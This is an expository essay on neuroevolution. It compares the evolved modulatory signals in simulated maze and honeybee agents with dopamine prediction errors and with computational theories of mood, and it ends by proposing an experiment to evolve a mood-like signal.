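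Their simplest rule would have two problems in the T-maze. While the agent is turning, r is 0, so nothing changes. When it reaches the food, r is 1.0 or 0.2, but the turn sensor reads 0, so the product for that sensor's connection is also 0. Apart from the effects of noise, the connection that decides the turn would never change. The network would need a loop to keep the turn signal active until the agent reached the food. Even then, a reward of 0.2 would strengthen the wrong turn, though less than a reward of 1.0 would strengthen the right one. The 2008 rule can avoid both problems through its C and D terms and through modulatory signals that are negative even when the reward is positive.

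In the second paper, *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026) study plasticity without modulation. They test whether it helps when conditions change without warning. A genome of 54 numbers controls how each network grows from a single cell. Their main evolutionary test is Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing itself upright. After 50 steps, the mass of the lower link doubles.

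Medvid and colleagues evolved networks with no plasticity, with plasticity at fixed settings, and with plasticity settings that evolved along with the network, in 30 runs each. Networks without plasticity reached a median fitness of 0.786, and those with evolved plasticity reached 0.775. The difference is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but networks with evolved plasticity took 10 generations to reach a fitness of 0.75, while those without plasticity took 3. Medvid and colleagues conclude that evolution found structures sturdy enough to cope with the heavier link, so the agents did not need to learn.

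Plasticity could help these networks. When Medvid and colleagues took randomly generated Acrobot networks of at least moderate ability and tuned each one's plasticity settings separately, between 87% and 96% of the networks in each performance group did better after the change of mass. But evolution reached a good score more easily by other means. They leave open whether evolution did not need plasticity or could not exploit it within 200 generations. They used a plain Hebbian rule with decay, and they list neuromodulation among the mechanisms they did not test.

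Both results are consistent with the one from the double maze, because in both the rewarded behaviour stays the same throughout an agent's life. In Acrobot, the physics changes but the goal does not, and one way of swinging can work for both masses. In the double maze, by contrast, a fixed route can average at most about 80 out of 195.2. But the 2026 papers show that a changing environment is not enough to make plasticity evolve, and that a global reward signal can be useful without any evolved neuron to shape it.

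### Conditions that favour a gate

Learning of any kind helps only if the best behaviour changes within a lifetime and no fixed compromise does nearly as well. Each change must also last long enough for the gains from adapting to outweigh the losses from discovering it. In the double maze, when the food really moves, a perfect agent makes about two trips for a small reward, and the new location then usually holds for dozens of trips. If the food moved at random after every trip, there would be nothing to learn. Medvid and colleagues cite theoretical work by Lange and Sprekeler that finds a sharp threshold between learning and not learning. Whether a system evolves to learn depends on how uncertain its surroundings are, how complex the task is and how long it has to live.

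Gating needs something more to be useful, since constant plasticity was enough for the bees and the single maze. The double-maze results suggest that gating helps when useful information is rare and the network must store a longer sequence before more arrives. But the double maze also has more ends, more turns per trip, longer lives and food moves that can leave the food in the same place. The study can't show which of these features produces the advantage. The researchers also used a larger population and more generations for the double maze, but they did so for all three conditions, so the comparison within that maze is fair. An experiment with longer corridors and a single junction would separate the effect of idle steps from that of sequence length. Soltoggio and colleagues tried longer corridors and found similar results, but they don't report how the gap between gated and ungated networks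 changed.

The gate also has to reach the connections that need to learn without affecting the others, as the simulated robots showed. This is easier when different neurons handle steering and reward learning than when one output neuron does both.

Finally, the gap may depend on the search method. In the double maze, the ungated plastic networks had a million lifetimes to match the gated ones, but selection was for reward alone. None of these studies tried a search designed for deceptive problems on them. If ungated networks reached 195 under novelty search, the gate would be making good learners easier to find. If they still fell short, the gate would more likely be adding an ability that constant plasticity lacks.

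## Whether the evolved signal is like dopamine

A gate sets when synapses change and by how much. Dopamine seems to do this too, but many neuroscientists think its level also reflects how the latest reward compared with what the animal expected. To judge whether an evolved signal resembles dopamine, we need to know what makes the evolved signal rise and fall.

### Three signs of a prediction error

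The reward prediction error, which Doya assigned to dopamine, is the gap between the reward received and the reward expected. Expectations can also change before any reward arrives, and the version of the error that Sutton and Barto developed for machine learning in the 1980s covers this case. If we ignore the discount on delayed rewards, the error at step t is

δ(t) = r(t) + V(t) − V(t−1)

where r(t) is the reward at that step and V(t) is the reward still expected from then on.

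Suppose a light comes on and a drop of juice worth 1 follows. An animal that hasn't learned the connection expects nothing, so the error is 0 at the light and 1 at the juice. Once the animal has learned it, the light raises V from 0 to 1, so the error there is 1. When the juice arrives, V falls back to 0 and the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that many dopamine neurons in macaques follow this pattern. According to Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, 55 to 80% of the neurons recorded in those experiments did three things:

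- they fired more at an unexpected reward;
- they fired more at a cue that predicted a reward, and no longer responded to the reward itself once the animal fully expected it;
- they fired less when an expected reward did not come.

Later experiments tested whether these signals cause learning. If a rat already knows that one cue predicts food, it learns little about a second cue added to the first, because the food is no surprise. When Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons in this situation, the rats did learn about the second cue. Other researchers found that inhibiting dopamine neurons had the effect of a negative prediction error.

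However, dopamine neurons differ in their genetic profiles and where they project, and many do not show this pattern. The pattern is clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens. Even there, a 2013 experiment found that dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the standard theory does not predict. The theory can explain this rise if expected value increases ever more steeply near the goal, but some researchers think the signal reflects value or motivation instead.

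### Wanting and liking

The best-known motivational account comes from the psychologists Berridge and Robinson, who separate wanting a reward from liking it. As *Progressing from Simple to Multidimensional Models Towards a Biopsychosocial Framework of Addiction* summarises their view, dopamine underlies wanting, and the brain's own opioids underlie liking. On this account, dopamine makes cues for a reward attractive, so the sight of a chocolate bar makes someone reach for it, whether or not they enjoy eating it much.

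*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, cites human studies in which drugs that block dopamine receptors reduced how much people wanted more of a food or drug but not how much they said they liked it. The review holds that wanting normally follows from a reward's value, and notes that exceptions like these often involve artificial interference with the dopamine system.

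A second line of evidence comes from animals that learn that a cue predicts food. Sign-trackers approach the cue, while goal-trackers go to where the food will appear. Both groups have learned the connection, so if dopamine signalled only prediction error, its response should move from the food to the cue in both. But *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a review of animal and human research, reports that the response moves in sign-trackers and stays at the food in goal-trackers. Blocking dopamine receptors also disrupts learning to sign-track but not learning to goal-track. The review concludes that these findings fit wanting better than prediction error.

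This is strong evidence against the idea that dopamine is only a prediction error, but it doesn't explain away the finding that rats learned about a redundant cue when their dopamine neurons were stimulated. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a debate in 2026 over whether to extend, revise or replace the prediction-error theory.

The dispute affects the comparison with evolved networks because a prediction error has to change synapses, whereas wanting has to change behaviour at once. The evolved modulatory neurons only change synapses, so they might resemble dopamine as a teaching signal, but they can't make an agent want anything until some weight has changed. A signal that modulated neurons' activity would be closer to wanting.

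### A neuron copied from the honeybee

The evolved network whose signal is most often compared with dopamine derives from a hand-designed model. Honeybees have a neuron called VUMmx1 that sends fibres throughout the brain and fires when the bee tastes sugar. In conditioning experiments, making this neuron fire can replace the sugar. It releases octopamine, and researchers regard it as the bee's counterpart to the dopamine neurons of mammals.

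Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Foraging in an Uncertain Environment Using Predictive Hebbian Learning*, built a model around such a neuron, which they called P. It receives signals for blue and yellow through adjustable weights and a signal for nectar through a fixed one. P responds to changes in its total input, so when the bee lands and the taste of nectar replaces the colour signal, P's output is the nectar received minus the weight of the colour just seen. This is a prediction error, and it changes the weight, which comes to represent the nectar expected from that colour. In flight there is no nectar, and P's output rises when a colour with a higher weight comes into view. The model uses P's output both to control learning and to bias the choice of action.

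Montague and colleagues compared the model with real bumblebees. Every blue flower held 2 microlitres of nectar, while a third of the yellow ones held 6 and the rest were empty, so the averages were equal. The real bees made 85% of their visits to blue flowers and the model bees 83%. When the experimenters swapped the colours, visits to blue fell to 23% for the real bees and 20% for the model bees.

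Virginia Tech's *What can honey bee brain chemistry teach us about human learning?* describes a 2026 study, involving Montague, that tracked four transmitters in a smell-processing area of the brain while real honeybees learned to associate an odour with sugar. Bees with an earlier and stronger octopamine–tyramine signal when they first smelled the odour, before it was paired with sugar, tended to learn faster. Dopamine and serotonin showed no such relationship. Because the octopamine–tyramine signal comes before the reward and predicts how fast a bee will learn, it looks more like a setting for learning than a prediction error.

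### Evolving the bee's learning rule

Montague and colleagues wrote their learning rule by hand. Niv, Joel and colleagues evolved one for an extended version of the same network in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* (2002). Their simulated bee starts each flight 8 or 9 units above a field of blue and yellow flowers. At every step it either keeps its heading or picks a new one at random, depending on P's output. Its fitness is the average nectar it collects per flight over a lifetime of 100 flights.

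In each generation, every flower of one randomly chosen colour holds 0.7 microlitres. A fifth of the flowers of the other colour hold 1 microlitre and the rest hold nothing, an average of 0.2. The colours swap at a random flight in the second or third quarter of the bee's life. A bee that chose between the colours at random would average 0.45 microlitres per flight.

The genome has 28 genes. Seven switch individual connections on or off, six set starting weights and two set how P's output controls the choice of heading. Eight set the learning rule's A, B, C and D for each of two groups of colour inputs, one for how much of each colour the bee sees and the other for how much that has changed since the last step. One gene sets the learning rate, and the last four allow a simple form of gating, in which learning in one group can depend on activity elsewhere.

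Niv and colleagues ran evolution ten times, with 100 bees for 500 generations, and five runs produced bees that learned. In all ten, fitness first jumped when the bees evolved a negative connection that kept them from landing outside the flowers. Only the successful runs had a second jump, when eight genes evolved almost together. Bees that lacked only one or two of the eight did not succeed. This is an extreme case of the difficulty that partly evolved learners face in the mazes, and it may explain why half the runs failed.

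Every successful network had the same four connections: for ground without flowers, changes in blue, changes in yellow, and nectar. Its colour weights could change only under a condition tied to the nectar input. Niv and colleagues see this as support for Montague's design, and it was the only design that worked among those their 28 genes could encode. When Soltoggio later evolved bee networks whose wiring could take any form, other designs also worked, and only about 10% of the successful networks used signals for changes in colour.

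### One landing, step by step

When a bee lands, the colour it was looking at disappears, so the input for the change in that colour is −1. All the other colour inputs are 0. P adds the nectar R, through a weight fixed at 1, to the colour's weight W multiplied by −1:

P = R + (−1) · W = R − W

The learning rule has the same four terms that the maze networks later used:

ΔW = η · [A·x_j·P + B·x_j + C·P + D]

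For the colour the bee chose, x_j is −1, which gives

ΔW = η · [(C − A)(R − W) + (D − B)]

For the other colour, x_j is 0, and only two terms remain:

ΔW = η · [C(R − W) + D]

In both formulas, W is the weight of the chosen colour. The first rule moves that weight towards the nectar received as long as C − A is positive. This was true in all five successful runs because evolution made A strongly negative. The second rule lets a good or bad surprise at one colour change the weight of the other.

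Niv and colleagues give the evolved numbers for two bees, an "exploiting" bee that mostly stays with the better colour and an "exploring" bee that keeps trying the other one. The table shows what happens when both weights are 0.5, the bee finds nectar of 1, and η is 0.8, about the value that evolved.

| | Exploiting bee | Exploring bee |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | −0.82, 0.15, 0.24, −0.04 | −0.92, 0.39, 0.16, 0.25 |
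| Change in chosen colour | 0.8 × (1.06 × 0.5 − 0.19) = 0.27 | 0.8 × (1.08 × 0.5 − 0.14) = 0.32 |
| Change in other colour | 0.8 × (0.24 × 0.5 − 0.04) = 0.06 | 0.8 × (0.16 × 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.26 |
| Weights afterwards | 0.77 and 0.56 | 0.82 and 0.76 |

Both bees learn about the chosen colour at nearly the same rate. But the exploring bee's weight for the other colour rises almost as much, mostly because D is positive, and its weights for the two colours stay close. If the flower is empty instead, the exploring bee's weight for the other colour rises by 0.14, while the exploiting bee's falls by 0.13.

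P has all three signs of a prediction error. An unexpected reward makes its output positive, and so does the sight of a colour with a high weight. An empty flower where the bee has usually found nectar makes it negative. The match isn't perfect, because P's output does not quite fall to zero when the reward never varies. The exploiting bee's weight stops changing when 1.06 × (R − W) equals 0.19, so P settles at 0.18. The weight is then a slight underestimate of the nectar.

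### Risk aversion without a dislike of risk

Like real bumblebees, the evolved bees avoid flowers with variable rewards. Niv and colleagues tested 200 of them with one colour that always held 0.5 microlitres and another that held 1 microlitre in half its flowers and nothing in the rest. Both colours had the same average reward, but the bees clearly preferred the constant one.

The preference follows from fast learning. In a simplified bee with a learning rate of 1, each colour's weight equals the last reward from it. If the bee picks the colour with the higher weight nine times in ten, it returns to the variable colour after 1.1 flights on average when the last variable flower was full (a weight of 1 against 0.5), and after 10 flights on average when it was empty (a weight of 0). Since half the variable flowers are empty, the bee visits that colour about once every 5.6 flights, or 18% of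 the time.

The effect of a bad experience lasts longer than that of a good one, because the bee stops visiting the flowers that could correct it. With slower learning, the variable colour's weight stays closer to 0.5, and the bias shrinks. Niv and colleagues prove that, for the basic prediction-error rule and under mild assumptions about how the bee chooses, some bias remains at any learning rate above zero and grows with the rate.

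In the earlier model, Montague and colleagues passed the amount of nectar through a function that levels off, so that 6 microlitres counted for less than three times as much as 2. Economists commonly explain risk aversion this way. The evolved bees had no such function. Those that evolved with only constant flowers, of 0.8 and 0.3 microlitres, were also risk-averse when they first met variable ones.

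Nothing in the network measures how much the rewards vary, although these bees may appear to dislike uncertainty. A lasting tendency that looks like an attitude can be a by-product of how a network learns from errors.

### Where the bees compute the error

Niv and colleagues say that P's output captures the activity of dopamine neurons, and they compare the evolved condition on learning with the way dopamine permits synapses in the brain to change. On the prediction-error view, dopamine does both jobs in the brain, but in the evolved bees different parts of the network do them.

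The condition acts as a gate that is either open or shut. Niv and colleagues describe it as the presence of reward, but they also say that an empty flower drives its colour's weight towards zero, which could not happen if the gate needed nectar to open. In effect, it opens at every landing. The gate carries no information about whether the flower was better or worse than expected. That information enters the rule through the activity of P, the receiving neuron, whose synapses are learning.

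P also steers the bee, so it is not a modulatory neuron. No single evolved modulator carries the prediction error in these bees. The experimenters also supplied the inputs for changes in colour, the fixed nectar weight and a neuron that adds them up, which together are most of what is needed to compute the error. Evolution selected from these parts and tuned the learning rule.

In the bees that Soltoggio evolved with free wiring, too, the modulatory neuron mainly signals when to learn, while the size of the reward acts mostly through the neuron that is learning. Of the 225 successful networks he examined, 220 used an input that signals landing. In about three quarters of the networks, this input excited the modulatory and standard neurons while the nectar input inhibited them. In the network he analysed most closely, landing adds 1.95 to the modulatory neuron's input and a reward of 0.8 subtracts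 only 0.24, so the neuron responds almost as strongly to a full flower as to an empty one. The nectar input has a much stronger connection to the output neuron, with a weight of −14.66.

### Recordings from the mazes

Soltoggio's thesis, unlike the 2008 conference paper on the T-mazes, contains recordings of modulatory activity from two networks that solved the double maze. One network solved it without the return trip. Its modulatory neuron is usually silent and becomes active at junctions. The neuron stays silent when the agent finds the large reward and turns negative when the agent finds a small one. In the other network, one of the two modulatory neurons follows the same pattern with the signs reversed.

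Soltoggio calls this a surprise signal and sees analogies with the prediction errors of dopamine neurons. His observations, which he presents as preliminary, only partly support the comparison. The response to a small reward resembles the dip that follows an omitted reward. The reversed signs in the second network don't matter, because the connection from the modulatory neuron can reverse them again.

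The activity at junctions is harder to interpret. It could be a response to a predictive cue, since a junction comes before the reward, or it could be a pulse that rewrites the network's turning weight, which may have to happen on every trip. When Soltoggio gave the networks only one processing step at each junction, modulatory networks still solved the maze while ungated plastic networks failed, which is evidence for the second explanation. A response to a predictive cue should grow as the agent learns that reward will follow, but the thesis does not report whether the junction response does.

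The silence at the large reward is ambiguous too. A prediction error should be zero when the agent expects that reward and positive when the agent finds it unexpectedly after the food has moved. Soltoggio does not separate these cases. If the neuron is silent in both, it could be comparing each reward with a fixed level. For example, a modulatory neuron could take the food signal with a weight of 1 and the signal for the end of an arm with a weight of −1. Its input would be 0 for a reward of 1.0 and −0.8 for a reward of 0.2. This requires no learned expectation, because the large reward was 1.0 in every generation and selection could build that number into the starting weights.

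Another of Soltoggio's experiments suggests that modulatory neurons do more than process reward signals or prediction errors. He gave agents in the double maze four extra inputs that showed which end held the large reward, so they no longer had to learn its location. Good networks still evolved considerably faster with modulatory neurons. Soltoggio concludes that these neurons also help a network produce complicated sequences.

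He makes another, less convincing comparison with dopamine. He says the agents with disabled modulation, which no longer sought out the large reward, curiously evoke anhedonia, the loss of pleasure. But those agents had lost the ability to change their behaviour in response to reward. The test doesn't show whether anything like pleasure had changed, and since wanting and liking can occur separately, we should be wary of inferring one from the other.

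### A test for evolved signals

A recording test would be easy to run because a researcher can read every neuron in these networks at every step. It should record each modulatory neuron's output and the total modulation m reaching each target, since two neurons might together encode an error that neither encodes alone. The double maze suits the test better than the single maze. In the single maze, an agent that finds the small reward in one arm can be sure that the large one is in the other, so finding it there need not be a surprise. In the double maze, an agent that finds a small reward at one end has three other ends left to try, and the expected reward at the next one is 1/3 × 1.0 + 2/3 × 0.2, or about 0.47.

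The table compares four possible signals at three moments. Only the pattern matters, because a network can reverse or rescale any of them.

| Possible signal | Large reward at the usual end | Small reward there after the food moves | Large reward at the first new end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction error | 0 | −0.8 | +0.53 |
| Comparison with a fixed level of 1.0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Raw reward | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
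| Gate that opens at every end | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two columns, the published recordings fit a prediction error and a fixed comparison equally well. Recordings for the last column would distinguish the two. Another test would be to change the rewards. If the large reward were 0.6 for a whole lifetime, a learned expectation would adjust and the signal would return to zero, while a fixed comparison would keep giving −0.4. An agent might fail this test only because its ancestors never encountered such rewards, so the researcher should also evolve agents whose reward sizes vary from one life to the next.

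The mazes have no cue that predicts when reward is more likely, so testing whether the signal shifts from the reward to a cue would require adding one. For instance, one of two lights could come on at the start of each trip, with food following only one of them. The light that signals food would have to vary between lifetimes. Otherwise selection could wire in a response to the right light, and the signal would appear at the cue from birth. A dopamine-like signal would respond to the food at first and shift to the light over a number of trips.

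A researcher would have to change the signal to show that it causes learning, as with the stimulated rats, because recordings can show only what it tracks. The researcher could wait until an agent reliably finds the large reward and then, as it reaches the food, replace m with the value recorded at a small reward. If the signal causes the agent to learn that its choice was bad, the agent should try a different end on the next trip, even though the reward was still large. This test would need to be repeated in many networks. Of the 50 modulatory runs in the double maze, 47 solved the task, with widely varying wiring, and recordings from two networks can't show how many of the others evolved anything like a prediction error.

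## Whether any evolved signal is like a mood

A reward prediction error is a brief response to one outcome, whereas a mood lasts through many outcomes and affects how an animal responds to things that did not cause it. A network could therefore contain a good copy of the dopamine signal and still have nothing like a mood. Several researchers have proposed functions for moods, and their accounts are precise enough to compare with what happens inside an evolved network.

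### Mood as the momentum of reward

In *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) propose that mood is a running average of recent surprises. They start from an experiment in which people rated their happiness while gambling for money. The ratings depended on whether things were going better than expected, not on how much the players had earned. A smartphone version with 18,420 participants gave the same result. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* reports that surprises affected mood more than expected winnings did in four other sets of gambling data.

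An animal might benefit from such an average when its sources of food change together. If rain makes every tree in a valley bear more fruit, an animal that learns about each tree separately has to discover the change again at each one. A good mood lets the animal apply what it learned at earlier trees to later ones by making it value each new fruit slightly more than the fruit is worth.

Eldar and colleagues write this as a small change to ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose v is the reward an animal expects from a source, r the reward it gets, and m its mood before the reward arrives. Then:

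surprise = r − v

v ← v + η · (surprise + f · m)

m ← m + η′ · (surprise − m)

The rates η and η′ set how fast expectation and mood change, and f sets how strongly mood affects the perceived reward. The table follows a player on a slot machine that pays 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with η = 0.2, η′ = 0.5 and f = 0.5. The player starts with an expectation of 0.5 and a mood of 0.

| Outcome | Mood beforehand | Outcome as the player counts it (r + f·m) | Expectation afterwards | Expectation without mood |
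|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Win | 0.25 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Win | 0.33 | 1.16 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Loss | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Loss | −0.24 | −0.12 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

The two losses pay the same, but the player counts the second as worse because the first has lowered the mood. The mood also affects how the player values other machines. If, after the three wins, the player tries a new machine, expects 0.5 and gets exactly 0.5, the expectation still rises to 0.53, even though the payment was no surprise.

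A mood that makes rewards seem larger also raises expectations of later rewards. Eldar and colleagues suggest that this feedback, when strong, could produce the cycles of bipolar disorder, in which a good mood raises expectations too far and the resulting disappointment brings on a bad mood. With the two rates in the table and a machine that always gives the same reward, the mood swings die out as long as f is below 6. That limit falls to 1.2 if mood averages the inflated surprises instead of the real ones, which is closer to Eldar and colleagues' verbal description of the cycle.

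Evidence for the effect on learning comes from an experiment in which participants learned about one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then learned about a second set with similar odds. Finally, they chose between machines from the two sets. Among people who described themselves as emotionally unstable, winners preferred machines from the second set, and losers preferred machines from the first.

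This part of the theory has less support than the idea that surprises change mood. In two studies described in *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories*, the wheel changed participants' mood until the end of the last learning block but had no significant effect on how well they learned. The size of the effect is also hard to estimate for any one person. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026) simulated people whose moods they knew exactly and used their mood ratings to estimate the strength of the feedback. Even when the ratings had no noise, the estimates correlated with the true values at no more than 0.65.

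### Mood as a verdict on one's choices

*A model of mood as integrated advantage* (Bennett, Davidson and Niv, 2021) bases mood on a different quantity, the advantage of an action. In reinforcement learning, this is how much better the action is than what the agent would get on average in the same situation. In a maze with arms worth 1.0 and 0.2, an agent that turns at random gets 0.6 on average, so the better arm has an advantage of 0.4 and the other has an advantage of −0.4. In the model, mood is a running sum of advantages in which older ones gradually count less.

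The accounts differ over windfalls. If food falls from the sky whatever the agent does, the surprise is positive, but no action has an advantage over any other. On a strict reading of the definition, the windfall should improve a mood that tracks surprise but not one that tracks advantage. Carrillo's group has also proposed that mood follows the average net value of actions, meaning reward minus effort. Such a mood would stay good as long as conditions did, whereas a mood based on surprise would fade once the agent came to expect those conditions.

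### Mood as a setting for risk and reward

In *The Evolutionary Origins of Mood and Its Disorders*, Nettle and Bateson (2012) treat a mood as a pair of thresholds, one for responding to signs of reward and the other for responding to signs of danger. Suppose an animal hears a rustle that might be a predator. If fleeing uses 1 unit of energy and staying beside a real predator does as much harm as losing 100 units, the animal does better to flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. The danger threshold should therefore be low, and most alarms will be false.

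The best threshold depends on how common predators are and on the animal's condition, and both tend to change little from one day to the next. An animal with moods therefore adjusts its thresholds to its recent experience. After a run of failures, it needs stronger signs of reward before it makes an effort. Nettle and Bateson call this state depressed mood, without implying illness. After a run of attacks, it needs weaker signs of danger before it reacts, which they call anxious mood. An animal can be in either state, both or neither.

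Nettle and Bateson argue that moods are most useful when conditions persist to an intermediate degree. An animal gains nothing by carrying a state over if current conditions don't help predict later ones, and it can set its thresholds once for life if conditions hardly ever change.

Trimmer, Paul and colleagues (2013) model a similar idea mathematically in *On the Evolution and Optimality of Mood States*. Their animal meets another that could be predator or prey, and gathers uncertain evidence until it has enough to approach or flee. The best evidence thresholds for approaching and for fleeing depend on the risk of a predator, the speeds of predators and prey, the size of the prey and the value of the animal's own life. All five factors affect the choice only through these two thresholds, so a brain that tracked just the thresholds could decide as well as one that tracked all five.

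Surprisingly, the model implies that a starving animal should be in a more positive mood than a well-fed one, because it has less to lose by approaching. Trimmer and colleagues calculated the best thresholds and did not simulate evolution, so the model shows that selection could favour such states, but not that it would produce them. They leave open whether the resemblance to felt moods is more than superficial.

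These thresholds immediately change what an animal does, without any learning. In an evolved network, they would correspond to activity modulation. Mood as Eldar and colleagues describe it changes what the animal learns from a reward, so it would correspond more closely to neuromodulated plasticity.

### Four requirements

Taken together, the accounts give four requirements that a researcher could check in a network without asking whether it feels anything.

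| Requirement | What to check |
|---|---|
| Persistence | The state lasts well beyond the event that caused it |
| Integration | The state reflects many outcomes, with recent ones counting for more |
| Breadth | The state affects choices unrelated to the events that caused it |
| Feedback | The state changes how the agent values later outcomes or learns from them |

Nettle and Bateson call a state a mood only if it spreads beyond the event or context in which it arose. A latch set for life by one bad event would persist but would not integrate anything. An ordinary learned expectation persists and integrates, but it normally concerns one source of reward and so lacks breadth.

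### Looking for a mood in the mazes

The modulatory total m in the maze networks does not persist by itself, so only a loop of standard neurons or changed weights could hold a mood. The printed double-maze network has no loops, so only its weights could hold one.

These networks could in principle store a mood in their weights. The connection from the food sensor to a modulatory neuron is plastic, so a run of large rewards could strengthen it, and each later reward would then cause a larger change elsewhere in the network. This would provide persistence, integration and feedback. Nobody appears to have looked for this in these networks. Soltoggio's recordings from two of them show pulses at junctions and after small rewards, but he did not compare responses at the same junction after a good run and after a bad one.

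A mood is unlikely to have evolved there, because the mazes never become richer or poorer. Each always has one large reward, and only its location changes. In both mazes, a small reward at the usual end makes a large one elsewhere more likely, so a mood that generalised from one end to the others would push expectations the wrong way.

A mood would also have little to affect in the maze agents, because they make one kind of decision and their networks average only a few neurons.

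The evolved bees of Niv and colleagues come closer to mood in one respect, since a surprise at one colour also changes the weight of the other, roughly as mood spreads from tree to tree. But the weight is an expectation that the bee subtracts from the nectar it receives, so a higher weight makes the same nectar look worse, whereas a good mood makes it look better. The field as a whole never became richer or poorer, so selection cannot have favoured this spread as a way of tracking richness.

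### Gas that lingers

GasNets are the nearest thing to a mood among evolved networks, because their modulatory signals outlast the activity that causes them. Phil Husbands and colleagues introduced them in 1998, inspired by nitric oxide, a gas that neurons release and that spreads through brain tissue regardless of how the neurons are connected. Each neuron in a GasNet has a position on a flat surface. It releases gas when its activity is high enough, or when there is enough gas around it.

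The gas concentration rises by an equal amount at each step of release until it reaches a maximum, and falls at the same rate after release stops. Evolution sets how far the gas reaches and how many steps the full rise takes, up to about ten. If the rise takes ten steps, a neuron that releases gas for four steps produces 0.4 of the maximum, which disappears four steps after release stops. Releasing gas for ten steps or more produces the maximum, which takes ten steps to disappear.

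One type of gas raises the gain of every neuron within reach, and another lowers it. At a higher gain, a weaker input can trigger an action, so raising the gain works much like lowering a threshold, which is what Nettle and Bateson say a mood does.

The gas acts on activity instead of learning because Husbands and colleagues designed it that way. The connection weights in their networks were fixed during a robot's lifetime, so there was no learning to modulate. A robot with a camera had to approach a triangle and ignore a square under varying lighting. This task did not require learning, because the correct shape never changed. Evolution found good controllers in fewer evaluations when the networks had gas.

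GasNets meet the requirement of breadth better than the others, since a cloud of gas affects neurons that have no connection to the one that released it. But the gas lasts only ten steps, a third of a trip in the double maze, and a mood would have to last for many trips. Neurons that release gas in response to gas could in principle keep each other active for much longer, but they would then act as a switch that stays on, which does not distinguish one good outcome from ten.

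The larger difference is that the robot received no reward input. The gas responds to camera input and the network's own activity, so it can't track how well the robot is doing. A GasNet evolved for a foraging task might use its gas that way, but nothing in this robot's task favoured it.

### Moods set by hand

In *Mood Manifolds* (2025), Fumarola and Ruan gave a reinforcement-learning agent three numbers that together make up its "computational mood". The first, which they link to dopamine, multiplies the prediction error whenever the agent learns. The other two, which they link to serotonin, encourage variety in the agent's choices and subtract a penalty from its rewards when danger is near. In one task, a maze with pellets to eat and ghosts to avoid, setting the danger penalty to 1 reduces the value of a 1-point pellet to 0.5 if it lies one cell from a ghost.

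Quadrupling the dopamine number raised the average score from 134 to 155. *Mood Swings*, the researchers' summary, reports that collisions with ghosts also rose, from 2.1% to 4.2% of episodes. Setting both serotonin numbers high lowered the average score to 124 and collisions to 0.7%.

Each number affects everything the agent learns, so the scheme's effects are as broad as a mood's. The danger penalty also changes how the agent values later outcomes. But the numbers stay the same throughout training, however well or badly the agent does, so they do not integrate its experience. They also did not evolve, since Fumarola and Ruan chose 36 combinations and trained new networks from scratch for each one.

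The summary also claims that changing the three numbers mid-episode changes the agent's behaviour within tens of steps, without any weight updates. In the printed algorithm, however, the numbers enter only the learning updates, and the network doesn't use them to choose actions. It is therefore hard to see how changing them could affect behaviour while the weights stay the same.

Programmers can hand-code a mood that integrates experience. Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, defines a "stress" signal as a running average of disappointments, in which pleasant surprises count as zero. If each new outcome has a weight of one tenth, two disappointments of size 1 raise stress from 0 to 0.19, and five pleasant surprises then reduce it to 0.11. Higher stress makes the whole network learn faster. The simulated agents in *Analyzing the effects of memory biases and mood disorders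 on social performance* have a mood that moves towards each new surprise, much like the one in Eldar and colleagues' equations. A programmer can meet most or all of the four requirements with one or two lines of code. Nobody seems to have shown that selection would meet them when that code is not already there.

### An experiment that could evolve a mood

The environment should reward agents for noticing that conditions in general have become better or worse. Suppose that on each turn an agent can visit a tree, visit a bush or stay at home, and that it detects trees and bushes with different sensors. A visit subtracts 0.5 from its reward, and finding food adds 1. In rich times, a visit to either finds food four times in five, for an average gain of 0.3. In poor times, it finds food one time in five, for an average loss of 0.3. Rich and poor times are equally common, and each turn has a 5%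 chance of switching from one to the other. An agent that always goes out gains nothing on average, while one that always knew whether times were rich or poor could gain an average of 0.15 per turn.

One success raises the chance that the next trip will fall in rich times from 50% to 77%, and a second raises it to 89%. After a failure following those two successes, the chance is still 65%, so the agent should go out again. An agent that remembered only the failure would put the chance at 23% and stay at home. An agent in this environment therefore benefits from integrating the outcomes of several trips, as well as from persistence.

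An agent that stays at home learns nothing. *Depression and anxiety* describes a model, also by Trimmer and colleagues, in which individuals who fail through bad luck in good times stop trying and never find out that they were unlucky. A state that fades would help by letting the agent try again. After ten trips spent at home, the chance of rich times has recovered from 23% to 41%. Going out then loses 0.06 on average, a small loss if it may reveal a rich period worth 0.3 per visit.

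The networks would need a signal that can last. One way is to use Soltoggio's proposed version of m, which moves only a fraction of the way towards its new value at each step, and to let that fraction evolve for each neuron. A fraction of 1 would reproduce the existing model. With trips of 20 steps, a fraction of 0.005 would leave about a third of the signal after ten trips. Mutation should also be able to change whether a modulatory neuron acts on learning or on gain, since theories of mood differ on which matters.

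Researchers would evolve three kinds of population: one in which conditions switch at random on every trip, one with the 5% chance, and one in which they stay the same for life. If Nettle and Bateson are right, a lasting signal that keeps updating should be most useful in the second.

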